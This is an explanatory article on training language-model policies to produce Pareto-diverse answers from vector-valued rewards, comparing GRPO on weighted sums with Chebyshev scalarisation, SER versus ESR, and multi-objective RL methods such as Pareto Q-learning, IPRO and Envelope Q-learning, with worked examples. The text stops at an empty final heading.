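# Training a policy to produce Pareto-diverse solutions from vector-valued rewards, compared with scalarised multi-objective reinforcement learning

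## What does it mean to train a model to produce a Pareto-diverse set of answers?

A language model can answer the same prompt many times, and in many tasks each answer earns several scores. For example, a program may pass some tests and fail others, and a reply to a customer may be accurate but curt. Engineers who train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well, usually add these scores into one number first. The model then drifts towards the one kind of answer with the highest total. Training for a Pareto-diverse set keeps the scores separate, to teach the model to produce several good answers with different strengths, so that a person or a search program can choose among them later. The term comes from the economist Vilfredo Pareto, who studied situations in which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses.

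### Learning from a single score

In reinforcement learning, the model is called a policy, which is a rule that assigns a probability to every possible output for a given prompt. A rollout is one complete output sampled from the policy during training, and the reward is the number used to score it. The reward might come from running a program's tests, from comparing a final answer with the known one, or from a reward model, a second network that predicts human judgements. Training adjusts the policy to increase its average reward.

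One widely used recipe for the adjustment is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning. For each prompt the algorithm samples a group of rollouts, scores them all, and measures how far each score lies from the group's average, in units of the group's standard deviation. The result is the rollout's advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

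Every token (a word or piece of a word) in rollout i gets the same advantage A_i. The update makes tokens more probable if their rollout has a positive advantage and less probable if it has a negative one. A cap limits how much any single update can gain from changing those probabilities, and a penalty discourages the policy from straying far from a reference copy of itself. An older method, PPO, needs a second network about the size of the policy to estimate the expected score. GRPO uses the group's average score instead, which saves a good deal of memory and computation.

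Suppose four rollouts score 1.0, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so the advantages are about +1.67, −0.33, −0.33 and −1. Training makes the first rollout more likely and the other three less likely. (Some implementations use the sample standard deviation, which is slightly larger and multiplies all four advantages by about 0.87.) Each advantage depends on the rest of the group, so a score of 0.4 would get a positive advantage if the group's mean were below 0.4. If all four rollouts had the same score, every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from their rewards.

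### From one score to a list of scores

Now take three programs that a model has written for the same task, and three tests. A 1 marks a pass.

| Program | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Each test result is a reward component, and the row is a vector-valued reward: (1, 1, 0) for A, (0, 0, 1) for B, (1, 0, 0) for C. Program A dominates C because it does at least as well on every test and better on at least one, so we can discard C without deciding which tests matter. Neither A nor B dominates the other. An answer is Pareto-optimal if no other answer dominates it, so A and B are Pareto-optimal and C is not. The reward vectors of the Pareto-optimal answers make up the Pareto front, which here has two points.

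Choosing between A and B does take an opinion about how much each component matters. A weighting expresses that opinion as a list of non-negative numbers, one per component, that sum to one. Linear scalarisation multiplies each component by its weight and adds the products to get a single score. Under equal weights, A scores 2/3 and B scores 1/3. Under the weighting (0.2, 0.2, 0.6), A scores 0.4 and B scores 0.6. A scores higher whenever the third test has less than half the weight, and B scores higher when it has more.

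An answer is supported if it is the single best one under some weighting, so A and B are both supported. Supported answers are always Pareto-optimal, but Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Vector Policy Optimization* that some Pareto-optimal answers are not the best under any weighting. Any method that scores answers only by weighted sums will overlook these answers.

The usual practice is to fix one target weighting, w*, before training. Suppose w* gives the three tests equal weight and a GRPO group contains A twice, B once and C once. The scores are 2/3, 2/3, 1/3 and 1/3, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. GRPO therefore penalises B and C equally, even though B is the only program in the group that passes the third test and C passes only a test that A also passes. This difference is visible in the reward vectors but lost in the weighted sum. After enough such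 updates, the policy will write little except A.

### Why a set can be worth more than its best member

A policy that always writes A may be just right for a user who takes only the first answer. The case for variety depends on test-time search, which means generating many candidates after training and then selecting or improving the best. In its simplest form, best-of-k selection, the user samples k answers, scores them all and keeps the top one.

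Researchers measure the benefit with two metrics. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k answers is fully correct, and best@k is the expected score of the best of k answers. In the earlier example, the four answers scored 1.0, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. If 1.0 means fully correct, pass@1 is 0.25. Three of the six possible pairs include the perfect answer, so pass@2 is 0.5. The best score is 1.0 in those three pairs and 0.4 in the others, so best@2 is 0.7. Best@1 is the plain average, 0.5, and best@4 is 1.0. A second pool of four answers that all score 0.5 has the same average, but its best@k is 0.5 for every k, so a developer who looked only at the average could not distinguish the two pools.

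Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, ran a controlled version of this comparison. They picked mathematics problems with at least three workable approaches and had models solve each problem by each approach. They then built candidate sets from the solutions, with equal size and equal expected quality, that differed only in how many approaches they covered. Sets with more approaches gained more from selection, whether by majority voting, best-of-k or counting a set as correct if any of its answers was correct. This held for three model families. However, when the team fine-tuned a model to seek out several approaches, accuracy improved mainly on problems where the model could carry out the alternative approaches successfully.

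Selection can also run in a loop. AlphaEvolve, Google's program-search system, maintains a population of programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes a repeating cycle in which a language model "mutates" some of the better programs and an evaluator scores the results. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) mentions that the system keeps its population varied with island models, in which separate populations evolve side by side, and MAP-Elites, an archive that keeps the best program of each type, where the type might depend on length or complexity. But an archive can only keep programs that the language model proposes, so it will hold little variety if the model suggests much the same change every time. In July 2026 Google made AlphaEvolve available to all its cloud customers, as Beyer (2026) announced in *We're rolling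 out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems*.

The last reason for wanting a set is that people often do not know their weighting in advance. AlphaEvolve's users write an evaluation function that returns scores on whatever metrics they choose. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) studied mathematicians and other experts using the system, and found that they spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would steer it towards valid solutions. Someone in that position cannot supply a reliable w* before training. A designer who can compare programs A and B, rather than five copies of A, may realise that the third test is the one that matters.

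### How training narrows a model's answers

Standard training does not reward a model for keeping more than one good answer. If two answers earn the same reward, the average reward is the same whether the policy splits its probability between them or puts it all on one. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse onto a few outcomes to this objective, and argues that careful tuning does not remove it. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, describe a feedback loop in which correct solutions that the policy already favours appear more often in the sampled groups, receive more reinforcement and so become even more likely.

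Longer training can make a model less likely to solve a problem in many attempts, even when its single-attempt accuracy barely changes. Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model for 20 passes through its training problems, with eight rollouts per problem. On two hard benchmarks, pass@1 (the success rate with one attempt) averaged 37.3% after the fifth pass and 37.7% after the twentieth, while pass@256 (the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts) fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

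Their explanation uses the formula pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the probability that each independent attempt succeeds. One success in eight rollouts suggests that p is about 1/8, which makes pass@256 practically 1. Further training on the problem therefore cannot raise pass@256, but it can still concentrate the policy on fewer solutions. This argument is slightly overstated, because a single success in eight is weak evidence about p. A problem with a true success rate of 1% will show at least one success in about 8% of groups of eight rollouts, and its pass@256 is roughly 92%, which leaves some room to improve. The broad point still holds, and it weakens the popular inference that falling pass@256 proves reinforcement learning teaches a model nothing new. When Chen and colleagues restricted updates to problems with no observed success, pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above that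 of the base model, the model before this training.

None of this shows exactly what becomes narrower. "Diversity" can refer to at least three things: how answers are worded, what strategy they follow, and which reward components they do well on.

Differences in wording and surface meaning are the easiest to measure. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) followed Olmo 3, an open model family with public checkpoints from every training stage, across 15 tasks. It compared answers by their sentence embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a text's meaning. The family's "Think" line lost 62% of the base model's diversity in supervised fine-tuning, where a model imitates written examples, before any reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model left 93% intact. So reinforcement learning is not always the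 main cause of the loss, although in the "Instruct" line it removed 37% of the base model's diversity on a set of school mathematics problems. Some of the loss is welcome, because training removes wrong answers, which vary a lot. Among correct answers alone, 38% of the drop remained on one coding benchmark and 83% on an instruction-following benchmark.

Strategy is harder to identify, because two solutions can make the same algebraic argument in different notation, or share notation and rest on different ideas. Lee and colleagues had a language model, checked against human labels, sort correct solutions by approach. Among 16 correct solutions to a problem, the average number of distinct approaches fell from 2.30 to 1.79 after GRPO in a 3-billion-parameter model, and from 1.96 to 1.76 in a 7-billion-parameter one. Pass@32 rose in both models, so a model can lose strategies without losing coverage,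 at least at 32 attempts. DIVER, which rewards textual differences between solutions, kept its measure of textual diversity high, but the average number of approaches in the smaller model fell to 1.52, lower than with plain GRPO.

The obvious remedy is to reward different strategies directly. *Poly-EPO* (Orney, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) scores a whole set of answers at once, multiplying the set's average reward by the diversity of its strategies, as judged by a language model. It reports gains of up to 20% in pass@k on mathematics. But when Lee and colleagues included a judge's count of approaches in the reward, the policy overfitted to that particular judge. Diversity fell by 18% according to that judge, but by 38% according to a second judge not used in training. Higher pass@k is valuable regardless of the judge's assessment, but showing that training has widened a model's range of strategies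 requires a judge not used in training.

Pareto-diverse training concerns the last of the three, variety in reward trade-offs, which doesn't always accompany the other two. Two programs built on different algorithms may pass the same tests and so have identical reward vectors, while two that differ by one boundary check may pass different tests. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues measure reward-space diversity by adding up the absolute differences between the components of two answers' reward vectors, then averaging over all pairs of answers. In the example, A and B lie 3 apart, and A and C lie 1 apart. The measure uses the task's own scores, so it needs no judge of style or strategy, but it inherits any flaws in those scores. Distance alone would be a poor goal, because a program that fails all three tests lies 2 away from A, further than C does. The Pareto front matters because the answers have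 to be good as well as different.

The same team measured how GRPO affects this kind of diversity on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require a model to combine facts from several paragraphs. Each answer's reward vector has four components for citing the right supporting paragraphs and one for the answer's overlap with the correct text. The base model, with 1.7 billion parameters, produced more than one distinct reward vector in 45.4% of its groups of three answers, compared with 10.8% after GRPO. The sampling settings were the same both times, so the drop came from training.

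That fall mostly reflects the loss of varied failures, because the base model had few good alternatives to lose. In a pool of 30 answers, the base model produced 4.04 distinct reward vectors on average, but only 0.88 of them were competent, meaning they reached half the maximum score. After GRPO, the pool held 1.33 distinct vectors, of which 1.09 were competent, and best@30 had risen from 0.423 to 0.728. The GRPO pool still lacks a second competent answer of a different kind, which is clearer from a comparison with Vector Policy Optimization, the team's own method. That method trains a model to write several answers in one output, and it reached 85.3% of groups and 2.44 competent distinct vectors per pool. These figures come from one training run per method on one small model.

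### One weighting, a stated weighting, or a set

There are three broad ways to handle a vector-valued reward. The simplest is to fix one set of weights and train on the weighted sum, as in the GRPO example above. This produces one policy for one trade-off, so a developer who wants five trade-offs has to train five times or hope that random sampling produces some variety.

A preference-conditioned policy takes the weighting as part of its input. During training it sees many weightings and earns reward according to the one it was shown. Afterwards a user can get a range of answers by repeating the question with different weights. This works only if the model responds to the weights, and there is some reason to worry that it won't. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, fine-tuned three models towards one side of disagreements about cultural values, such as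 individualism against collectivism. As training went on, explicit instructions to answer from the opposite side worked less and less well. Refusal explained only a small share of the failures; mostly the models could no longer tell which answer matched the requested view. The result raises a concern about preference-conditioned policies but doesn't test them, because the training always rewarded the same side, which such policies are meant to avoid.

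The remaining option is a set-level objective, which rewards a group of answers together. The group can come from separate samples or from a multi-answer rollout, a single output in which the model writes several answers in sequence and can see the earlier ones. The reward might be the set's best score under each weighting, averaged over many weightings, or the hypervolume, which is the area or volume of reward space that the set dominates. Under either reward, an answer's contribution depends on what it adds to the others. Once A is in the set, a second copy of A or a copy of C adds nothing under any weighting, but B raises the best available score whenever the third test carries more than half the weight.

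## Which trade-offs does a weighted sum of rewards miss?

Suppose a model can write three replies to a customer, and two reward models score every reply from 0 to 1, one for accuracy and one for courtesy. The accurate reply scores (1, 0), the courteous reply (0, 1) and the balanced reply (0.49, 0.49). The balanced reply is Pareto-optimal, because neither of the other two scores at least as high on both measures. But it never has the highest weighted sum. If accuracy has weight w and courtesy has weight 1 − w, the weighted sum is w for the accurate reply, 1 − w for the courteous reply and 0.49 for the balanced reply. The larger of w and 1 − w is always at least 0.5, so one of the other two replies always scores higher than the balanced one.

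These three reward vectors come from Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, who call this a blind spot. Neither trying more weightings nor using a preference-conditioned policy removes it.

### Why only the corners win

If each reply is plotted as a point, with accuracy on the horizontal axis and courtesy on the vertical axis, all points with the same weighted score lie on a straight line whose slope depends on the weights. A higher score moves the line outwards without turning it, so the best reply is the last point the line touches. If a rubber band were stretched around all the points, the moving line would always leave it at a corner or, when parallel to a straight stretch, along that whole stretch. The supported replies are the corners on the outward side. The balanced reply sits just inside the straight stretch from (1, 0) to (0, 1), so the line always passes it before reaching the last point.

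A small improvement would make the balanced reply supported. At (0.5, 0.5) it would tie with the other two under equal weights. At (0.51, 0.51) it would win whenever w lay between 0.49 and 0.51, which is 2% of the possible weightings, and at (0.6, 0.6) it would win under 20% of them. A developer who tries only a few weightings can therefore miss supported answers too, but trying more will eventually find them.

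A user may want an unsupported answer. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a mining company that can send its equipment to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a site with a little of both. The owner may prefer the mixed site because it partly satisfies two groups of clients. If that site holds too little in total, it will not rank first at any pair of mineral prices, so no weighted sum can represent the owner's preference.

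*Pareto Multi-Task Learning* (Lin, Zhen and colleagues, 2019) shows that weighted sums miss trade-offs on a synthetic problem whose Pareto front curves inwards between its ends. A hundred runs with random weightings could not cover the front. The paper's method, which confines each run to a different region of the trade-offs, produced widely spread solutions in ten runs.

A weighted sum can miss Pareto-optimal programs only when scores are graded. If each component is the pass or fail result of one test, every Pareto-optimal program is supported. When such a program passes some tests, weighting those tests equally and the rest at zero gives it a score of 1, the maximum. Another program can match that score only by passing all the same tests, so it either has the same reward vector or dominates the first program, and Pareto-optimality rules out the second case.

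If the tests are grouped, a weighted sum can again miss good compromises. Suppose there are twenty tests in two groups of ten. One program passes the whole first group, another passes the whole second group, and a mixed program passes four tests in each. If each test is a separate component, the mixed program has the highest weighted sum when all the weight is on the eight tests it passes. If the only components are the fractions passed in each group, the mixed program scores (0.4, 0.4) and cannot rank first under any weighting. Developers who combine many checks into a few headline scores may therefore prevent any weighted sum from selecting a good compromise.

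### Random policies fill in the gaps, on average

However, a policy can choose its answers at random, as language models normally do. If the model sends the accurate reply half the time and the courteous reply the other half, its average reward vector is (0.5, 0.5), which beats the balanced reply on both components. Other proportions give the other points on the line between (1, 0) and (0, 1).

The same trick works for any two policies. Tossing a coin to choose between them gives an average on the line that joins theirs, so the set of achievable averages is convex. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, proved that in tasks with finitely many states, actions and steps, this set is a convex polytope, a flat-sided shape with finitely many corners. They also proved that if policies may be random, every Pareto-optimal policy is a best policy under some weighting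 with all weights positive. If policies must be deterministic, some Pareto-optimal policies may not be best under any such weighting.

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues prove that for every answer, some random mixture of supported answers scores at least as well on average on every component. They first show that for any weighting of the components, some supported answer has a weighted score at least as high as the given answer's. The minimax theorem from game theory then implies that a single mixture does at least as well on average under all weightings.

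Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2020) devised a small multi-step game called Space Traders in *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*. A ship delivers a cargo to another planet and returns, and the two objectives are a high chance of success and a short journey. One deterministic policy succeeds 90% of the time and takes 14.5 units of time on average. It is Pareto-optimal among the deterministic policies but unsupported. A mixed policy does better on both objectives, succeeding 90.25% of the time and taking 13.225 units on average. It teleports out and takes the safe route home on 65% of trips, and takes the safe route both ways on the other 35%.

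Every point on the front is optimal in expectation under some weighting, but that weighting may not single it out. In the customer example, only equal weights make any mixture optimal, and they give every mixture the same score of 0.5, including the two that always send the same reply. Training on that score therefore does not favour a half-and-half mixture over a 90-to-10 one. Qiu and colleagues point out that a weighted sum cannot distinguish the policies on any flat part of a front, so a user cannot choose among them by adjusting the weights.

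### Average outcomes and individual outcomes

Another weakness of the mixture is that no customer gets a reply scoring (0.5, 0.5). Half get a rude but accurate reply, and half get a polite but wrong one. Whether this matters depends on when quality is judged, before or after the scores are averaged across replies.

Let u be the utility function, a rule that turns a reward vector into one number for how much the user values it. There are two ways to apply it to a random policy:

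Scalarised expected return (SER): u(E[r])

Expected scalarised return (ESR): E[u(r)]

Here r is the reward vector of one complete attempt and E means the average over attempts. SER averages the vectors first and then judges the average. ESR judges each attempt and then averages the judgements. For a weighted sum the order makes no difference, but for other utilities it can reverse the ranking. Suppose a reply is only as good as its worse component, so that u is the minimum of the two:

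| Policy | Average vector | SER with the minimum | ESR with the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the accurate reply | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Accurate or courteous, half the time each | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Always the balanced reply | (0.49, 0.49) | 0.49 | 0.49 |

The mixture scores highest by a small margin under SER, but scores zero under ESR. *AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) shows a similar reversal with a different utility, the sum of the logarithms of the components. In its two-step example, an even mixture of the two extreme actions scores log 25 under SER and log 9 under ESR, while the middle action scores log 16 under both. A weighted sum with unequal weights selects one of the extremes, each of which scores log 9.

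SER suits cases where the average over many runs matters, and ESR suits cases where the result of a single run matters. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company that processes large numbers of videos every day and should use SER because it cares about its average power use, throughput and delay. A patient undergoes a treatment once and gains nothing from the average outcome of other patients, so ESR is appropriate there. *A Review of the Deep Sea Treasure problem* (2021) applies the same distinction to search. SER fits traffic lights because they must work well over many runs, while ESR is a better fit for an evolutionary search for a neural network design, which runs once and whose result the user keeps.

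ESR is also the right starting point when a user selects among individual samples, because best-of-k selection applies the utility to each answer before any averaging. If the utility is the minimum reward, the best of a hundred replies from the mixture is still worth 0, since selection cannot average two replies into one, while a single balanced reply is worth 0.49. A search program might rewrite the accurate reply more politely, but that would be a new answer with its own reward vector.

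Convexity is therefore only limited reassurance, because the theorems about random policies concern average vectors. Much of the field that produced them also works with averages. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) calls scalarised expected returns (SER) the most common criterion in multi-objective reinforcement learning and expected scalarised returns (ESR) badly understudied. Someone who will pick one program out of thirty needs to know which individual programs the policy can produce, and the balanced one is still missing from those.

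### Scores that can find a compromise

Chebyshev scalarisation is the best-known alternative to the weighted sum. It starts from an ideal point z, which holds the best achievable value of each component, often raised by a small amount. It then measures how far an answer falls short of the ideal on each component, multiplies each shortfall by its weight, and keeps only the largest:

Chebyshev score = max over i of w_i (z_i − r_i)

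A lower Chebyshev score is better. In the customer example, the ideal point is (1, 1). Under equal weights, the accurate and courteous replies each score 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and the balanced reply scores 0.5 × 0.51 = 0.255, so it wins, as it does for any accuracy weight between about 0.34 and 0.66. On the plot, points with equal Chebyshev scores form a right angle instead of a straight line, and its corner can fit into a dent in the front.

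Qiu and colleagues proved that varying the Chebyshev weights can find every Pareto-optimal policy, whether or not random policies are allowed. The weights also control which policy is selected on a flat front. In the customer example, if the score applies to average vectors, the accuracy weight equals the share of accurate replies, so a weight of 0.3 selects the policy that sends the accurate reply 30% of the time.

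The score can tie a Pareto-optimal answer with one that matches it on the component with the largest shortfall but is worse on others. The version given by Roijers and colleagues breaks such ties by adding a small multiple of the sum of the weighted shortfalls.

Other non-linear rules include the minimum, the sum of logarithms, and thresholds. For instance, *gTLO* (Dornheim, 2022) builds on a rule that maximises one component once the others reach minimum levels. These rules can express preferences that a weighted sum cannot, but they cause problems for many standard learning algorithms.

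The problem comes from the Bellman equation, which underlies methods such as Q-learning. It defines the value of a situation as the immediate reward plus the value of the next situation, so an agent can choose well by looking only at the present and the future. This requires the score of an episode to be the sum of the scores of its steps, which is true for weighted sums but generally false for other ways of combining rewards.

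In a numerical example from Roijers and colleagues, an agent earns (0, 3) and then (3, 0), the ideal point is (3, 3), and the weights are equal. The total equals the ideal point, so its shortfall is zero. Scoring each step separately and adding the results gives a shortfall of 3.03, including the small tie-breaking term. An agent that learned from the step scores would therefore rate this ideal episode as poor.

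The best action can therefore depend on past rewards, even when the agent is in the same state. Suppose the utility is the minimum of the two reward totals, and the agent must choose between a final reward of (4, 4) and one of (0, 5). If it has already collected (3, 3), the first choice gives (7, 7), with utility 7, and the second gives (3, 8), with utility 3. If it has collected (5, 0), the first gives (9, 4), with utility 4, and the second gives (5, 5), with utility 5.

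For ESR, the Bellman equation works again if the agent's state includes the rewards so far and each step earns the change in utility that it causes, because these changes add up to the utility of the whole episode. Kim and colleagues use this construction. It gives the agent many more states to learn about.

SER is harder because the value of an action depends on what happens in other episodes. In Space Traders, suppose the user wants the fastest policy that succeeds more than 88% of the time on average. The best deterministic policy takes the direct, slightly risky route out and the safe route home. Vamplew and colleagues worked out that a Q-learning agent with this threshold would instead take the direct route home, because it is faster and its 90% success rate is above the threshold. Taking a risk on the way out as well would bring overall success below 88%, so the agent has to take the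 slow, safe route out. The resulting policy also succeeds 90% of the time but takes 19.9 units of time instead of 14.5, so it is dominated. Remembering past rewards would not help, because a ship that reaches the other planet has not yet received any reward for success, whichever route it took.

Methods that adjust the policy directly avoid the Bellman equation, but under SER their estimates are biased because they apply a non-linear function to a noisy average. *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how to overcome this problem for concave utilities, which favour balance between objectives. With its estimator, the number of samples needed for an error of ε grows roughly as 1/ε², the best rate known for ordinary reinforcement learning.

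Much of this difficulty disappears for a language model that receives one reward vector at the end of each answer, because GRPO scores complete rollouts and does not use the Bellman equation. A developer can use the minimum or the Chebyshev score of each answer's reward vector as the reward, which trains the model for ESR. The obstacle in this setting is choosing the right utility before training.

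### Deep Sea Treasure

*Divide and Conquer* (2024) notes that early work on learning deterministic policies with Chebyshev scores offered no guarantees and was tested only on small, discrete problems. Qiu and colleagues' algorithms have proven guarantees but apply only to stochastic policies. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (Shah and Jeewa, 2025) makes a direct comparison on Deep Sea Treasure, a standard test.

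In this game, a submarine searches a grid for treasure. More distant treasures are worth more, but the submarine loses one point with each step, so the two reward components are treasure and time. The version in the study has ten Pareto-optimal solutions, and its front curves inwards, a shape that weighted sums handle poorly.

Shah and Jeewa compared Pareto Q-learning with two forms of multi-objective Q-learning. Multi-objective Q-learning estimates a vector of future rewards for each action, then picks actions by a single score, which was a weighted sum in one form and the Chebyshev score in the other. They trained each form separately under 11 weightings, from (0, 1) to (1, 0) in steps of 0.1, for 400,000 steps per weighting. Pareto Q-learning learns many trade-offs in one run and compares them by Pareto dominance and related measures instead of weights. The researchers averaged all results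 over ten random seeds.

| Method | Solutions found, of 10 | Hypervolume | Distance from the true front |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, weighted sum | 2 | 777.66 | 4.123 |
| Q-learning, Chebyshev | 3 | 779.28 | 3.611 |
| Pareto Q-learning | 9 | 801.82 | 0.137 |
| True front | 10 | 801.84 | 0 |

The weighted sum found only the two ends of the front, the nearest treasure and the most distant one, as expected from the geometry. Nine of the 11 training runs therefore found no additional solutions. With rewards discounted by 10% per step, the two ends score (1, −1) and (18.61, −8.64). A policy that chose between them by coin toss would average about (9.8, −4.8), although no single voyage would achieve that score. This average is better on both rewards than (6.78, −7.46), the one solution that Pareto Q-learning missed.

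The Chebyshev score did much worse than its coverage theorem might suggest. It usually found one extra solution, which varied between runs. The eleven evenly spaced weightings may have been the wrong ones, or the loss of additivity may have disrupted the Q-learning. The experiment cannot separate these causes. Shah and Jeewa also saw both scalarised methods find solutions early in training and then lose them.

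Hypervolume, the area that a set of solutions dominates, shows little of the difference, so the number of solutions found is safer evidence. The weighted sum missed eight of the ten solutions and still reached 97% of the true hypervolume, because the team measured the area from a distant reference point, (0, −50), and the two solutions at the ends account for most of it. The paper's appendix also gives a different true hypervolume, 854, for the same discount rate.

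In a second game, Four-Room, the ranking reversed. The game has three objectives, its true front is unknown, and it has too many situations for Pareto Q-learning to handle. With 64 weightings, the weighted sum found 12 solutions with a hypervolume of 71.4, and the Chebyshev score found 9 with a hypervolume of 49. So a score that can represent every trade-off in principle may still be the worse choice for a particular learning algorithm. Both games are tiny compared with language model tasks, and neither experiment used a language model.

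### One weighting needs only one answer

Training on a weighted sum can lose alternatives even without the inward curve. If the balanced reply improves to (0.7, 0.7), all three replies become supported. Under equal weights, the balanced reply now scores 0.7, while the accurate and courteous replies each score 0.5. Moving probability from either of those to the balanced reply raises the policy's average score, so the best policy always sends the balanced reply.

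This happens for any fixed weighting and any shape of front. A policy's average score cannot exceed the score of its best answer, so a policy that always gives the top answer is optimal. Roijers and colleagues state the equivalent result for tasks with many steps, that for each weighting some deterministic policy does as well as any random one.

Replacing the weighted sum with a Chebyshev score can change which answer scores highest, but always giving that answer is still optimal if each answer is scored separately. SER with a concave utility can be an exception. In the original customer example, when the utility is the minimum of the average rewards, the half-and-half policy scores strictly higher than any single reply. But this utility rewards a good average, so it would favour the mixture even if every customer needed a reply that was both accurate and courteous.

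Redrawing the weights at random during training does not by itself reward diverse answers. If the model writes one answer without seeing the weights, that answer's expected score is its score under the average weights, so always giving the same answer can still maximise the expected score.

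## How does standard multi-objective reinforcement learning obtain different trade-offs?

A policy trained on one fixed weighted sum of rewards needs only one kind of answer to maximise that sum, so a developer who wants several trade-offs needs another source of variety. The oldest method is to train several policies. Later methods train one policy that takes the weighting as part of its input, or blend a few trained models into many. In nearly all of these methods, the variety comes from outside the policy, because someone changes the setting and the policy gives its best answer for that setting.

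### A separate policy for each weighting

The developer picks a list of weightings, trains one policy on each weighted sum of the rewards, and keeps them all. The user then chooses the policy whose weighting is closest to the one they want, or tries them all on sample prompts. This needs only an ordinary training algorithm, and no policy can ignore its weighting, because it was trained on no other.

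Training a separate policy for each weighting can require many runs. With weights in steps of 0.1, there are 11 possible weightings for two reward components, 66 for three and 1,001 for five. Coarser steps are risky because, as Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) point out in *Rewarded soups*, a small change in preferences can greatly change the best policy. Finer steps may be wasteful because many weightings can lead to the same solution. In Deep Sea Treasure, nine of the 11 weighted-sum runs reached the same one.

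Some methods choose their training runs more carefully. PG-MORL (2020) predicts which weightings are worth training on next. C-MORL (2025) trains a few policies on fixed weightings, then fills the gaps by maximising one reward component while keeping the others above set levels. Both still store a collection of policies from which the user has to select one.

### Searching for the front without weights

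Pareto Q-learning, which found nine of the ten treasures in Shah and Jeewa's experiment, does not use weightings during learning. Ordinary Q-learning stores one number for each action in each situation, whereas Pareto Q-learning stores a set of reward vectors, one for each trade-off that still seems reachable after that action. To update a set, it pools the vectors for all the actions available in the next situation, removes the dominated ones, and adds the immediate reward to each of the rest. After training, the user picks a vector from the starting situation and the agent takes the actions that lead to it. The sets can grow large, and the method needs a table of situations, which would be too big to build for any language model task.

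*Divide and Conquer* (2025) introduces Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation (IPRO), which instead finds the Pareto front by solving a series of ordinary training problems. IPRO first maximises each reward component separately to find the best possible score on each. It then repeatedly chooses a reference point and runs a solver that searches for a policy better than that point on every component.

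Suppose the customer-service model from the last section must always send the same kind of reply. The first two runs find the accurate reply, (1, 0), and the courteous one, (0, 1). IPRO next searches for a policy that beats (0, 0) on both components, and the solver returns the balanced reply, (0.49, 0.49). The algorithm can now discard every point that this reply dominates. It can also discard every point that beats the reply on both components, because the solver would have returned a better policy if one existed. Two rectangles remain, so IPRO tries (0.49, 0) and (0, 0.49) as reference points. If the solver finds no policy that beats either point on both components, the search ends, having found the balanced reply that no weighted sum can select.

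The user gives IPRO only a tolerance, τ. If the solver is reliable, IPRO returns a list of policies that comes within τ of every point on the Pareto front. If the solver wrongly reports failure, IPRO stops searching a region that may contain good policies. It can replay its search if a later result reveals the mistake, but otherwise the region stays excluded.

Each query to the solver is a full training run. If the range of each component spans k tolerances, the worst case for d components is

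k^d − (k − 1)^d

queries. With k = 10, that means 19 queries for two components, 271 for three and 40,951 for five. A program with dozens of separately scored tests is far out of reach.

### One policy that reads the weighting

In *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation*, Yang, Sun and Narasimhan (2019) trained a single network to cover all linear weightings of the objectives. The network takes the current situation and a weighting, and predicts a vector of future rewards for each action. The agent takes the action whose vector has the highest weighted sum.

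Envelope Q-learning lets the network reuse what it has learned under one weighting to improve its behaviour under another. Suppose the agent is learning for the weighting (0.8, 0.2), and the network's best prediction for that weighting is (5, 5), which scores 5. While training with (0.6, 0.4), the agent has already found a way to earn (8, 3), which would score 7 under (0.8, 0.2). A standard update uses only the predictions for the current weighting, so it trains the network on (5, 5). The envelope update also searches the predictions for a sample of other weightings, so it trains the network on (8, 3). The algorithm also replays each stored experience under many weightings, so the network can learn about all of them from one episode.

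In a fruit-picking game, the agent walks down a branching tree to one of 64 fruits, each with different amounts of six nutrients. Every fruit is best under some weighting of the nutrients. Envelope Q-learning scored 0.987 out of 1 for recovering the optimal fruits, against 0.914 for a network with the standard update. Both networks did worse with 128 fruits. In a version of Super Mario with five reward components, Envelope Q-learning had an average weighted score of 321, against 163 for the standard update, though both figures varied widely between runs. The two methods scored almost the same, 0.994 and 0.989, in a version of Deep Sea Treasure whose front lacks the inward curve.

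A conditioned policy needs only one training run, but the user has to supply a weighting for every answer. Yang and colleagues tried to avoid this by having the agent infer a hidden weighting from ordinary scores. The agent tried different weightings and kept those that scored well. In the fruit game, it needed only 15 episodes to put 96% of the weight on protein when only protein counted. It did worse in Super Mario, where after 100 episodes it gave the most weight to the wrong component in two of five variants. For instance, it preferred coins when only defeating enemies counted.

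### When the policy ignores the weighting

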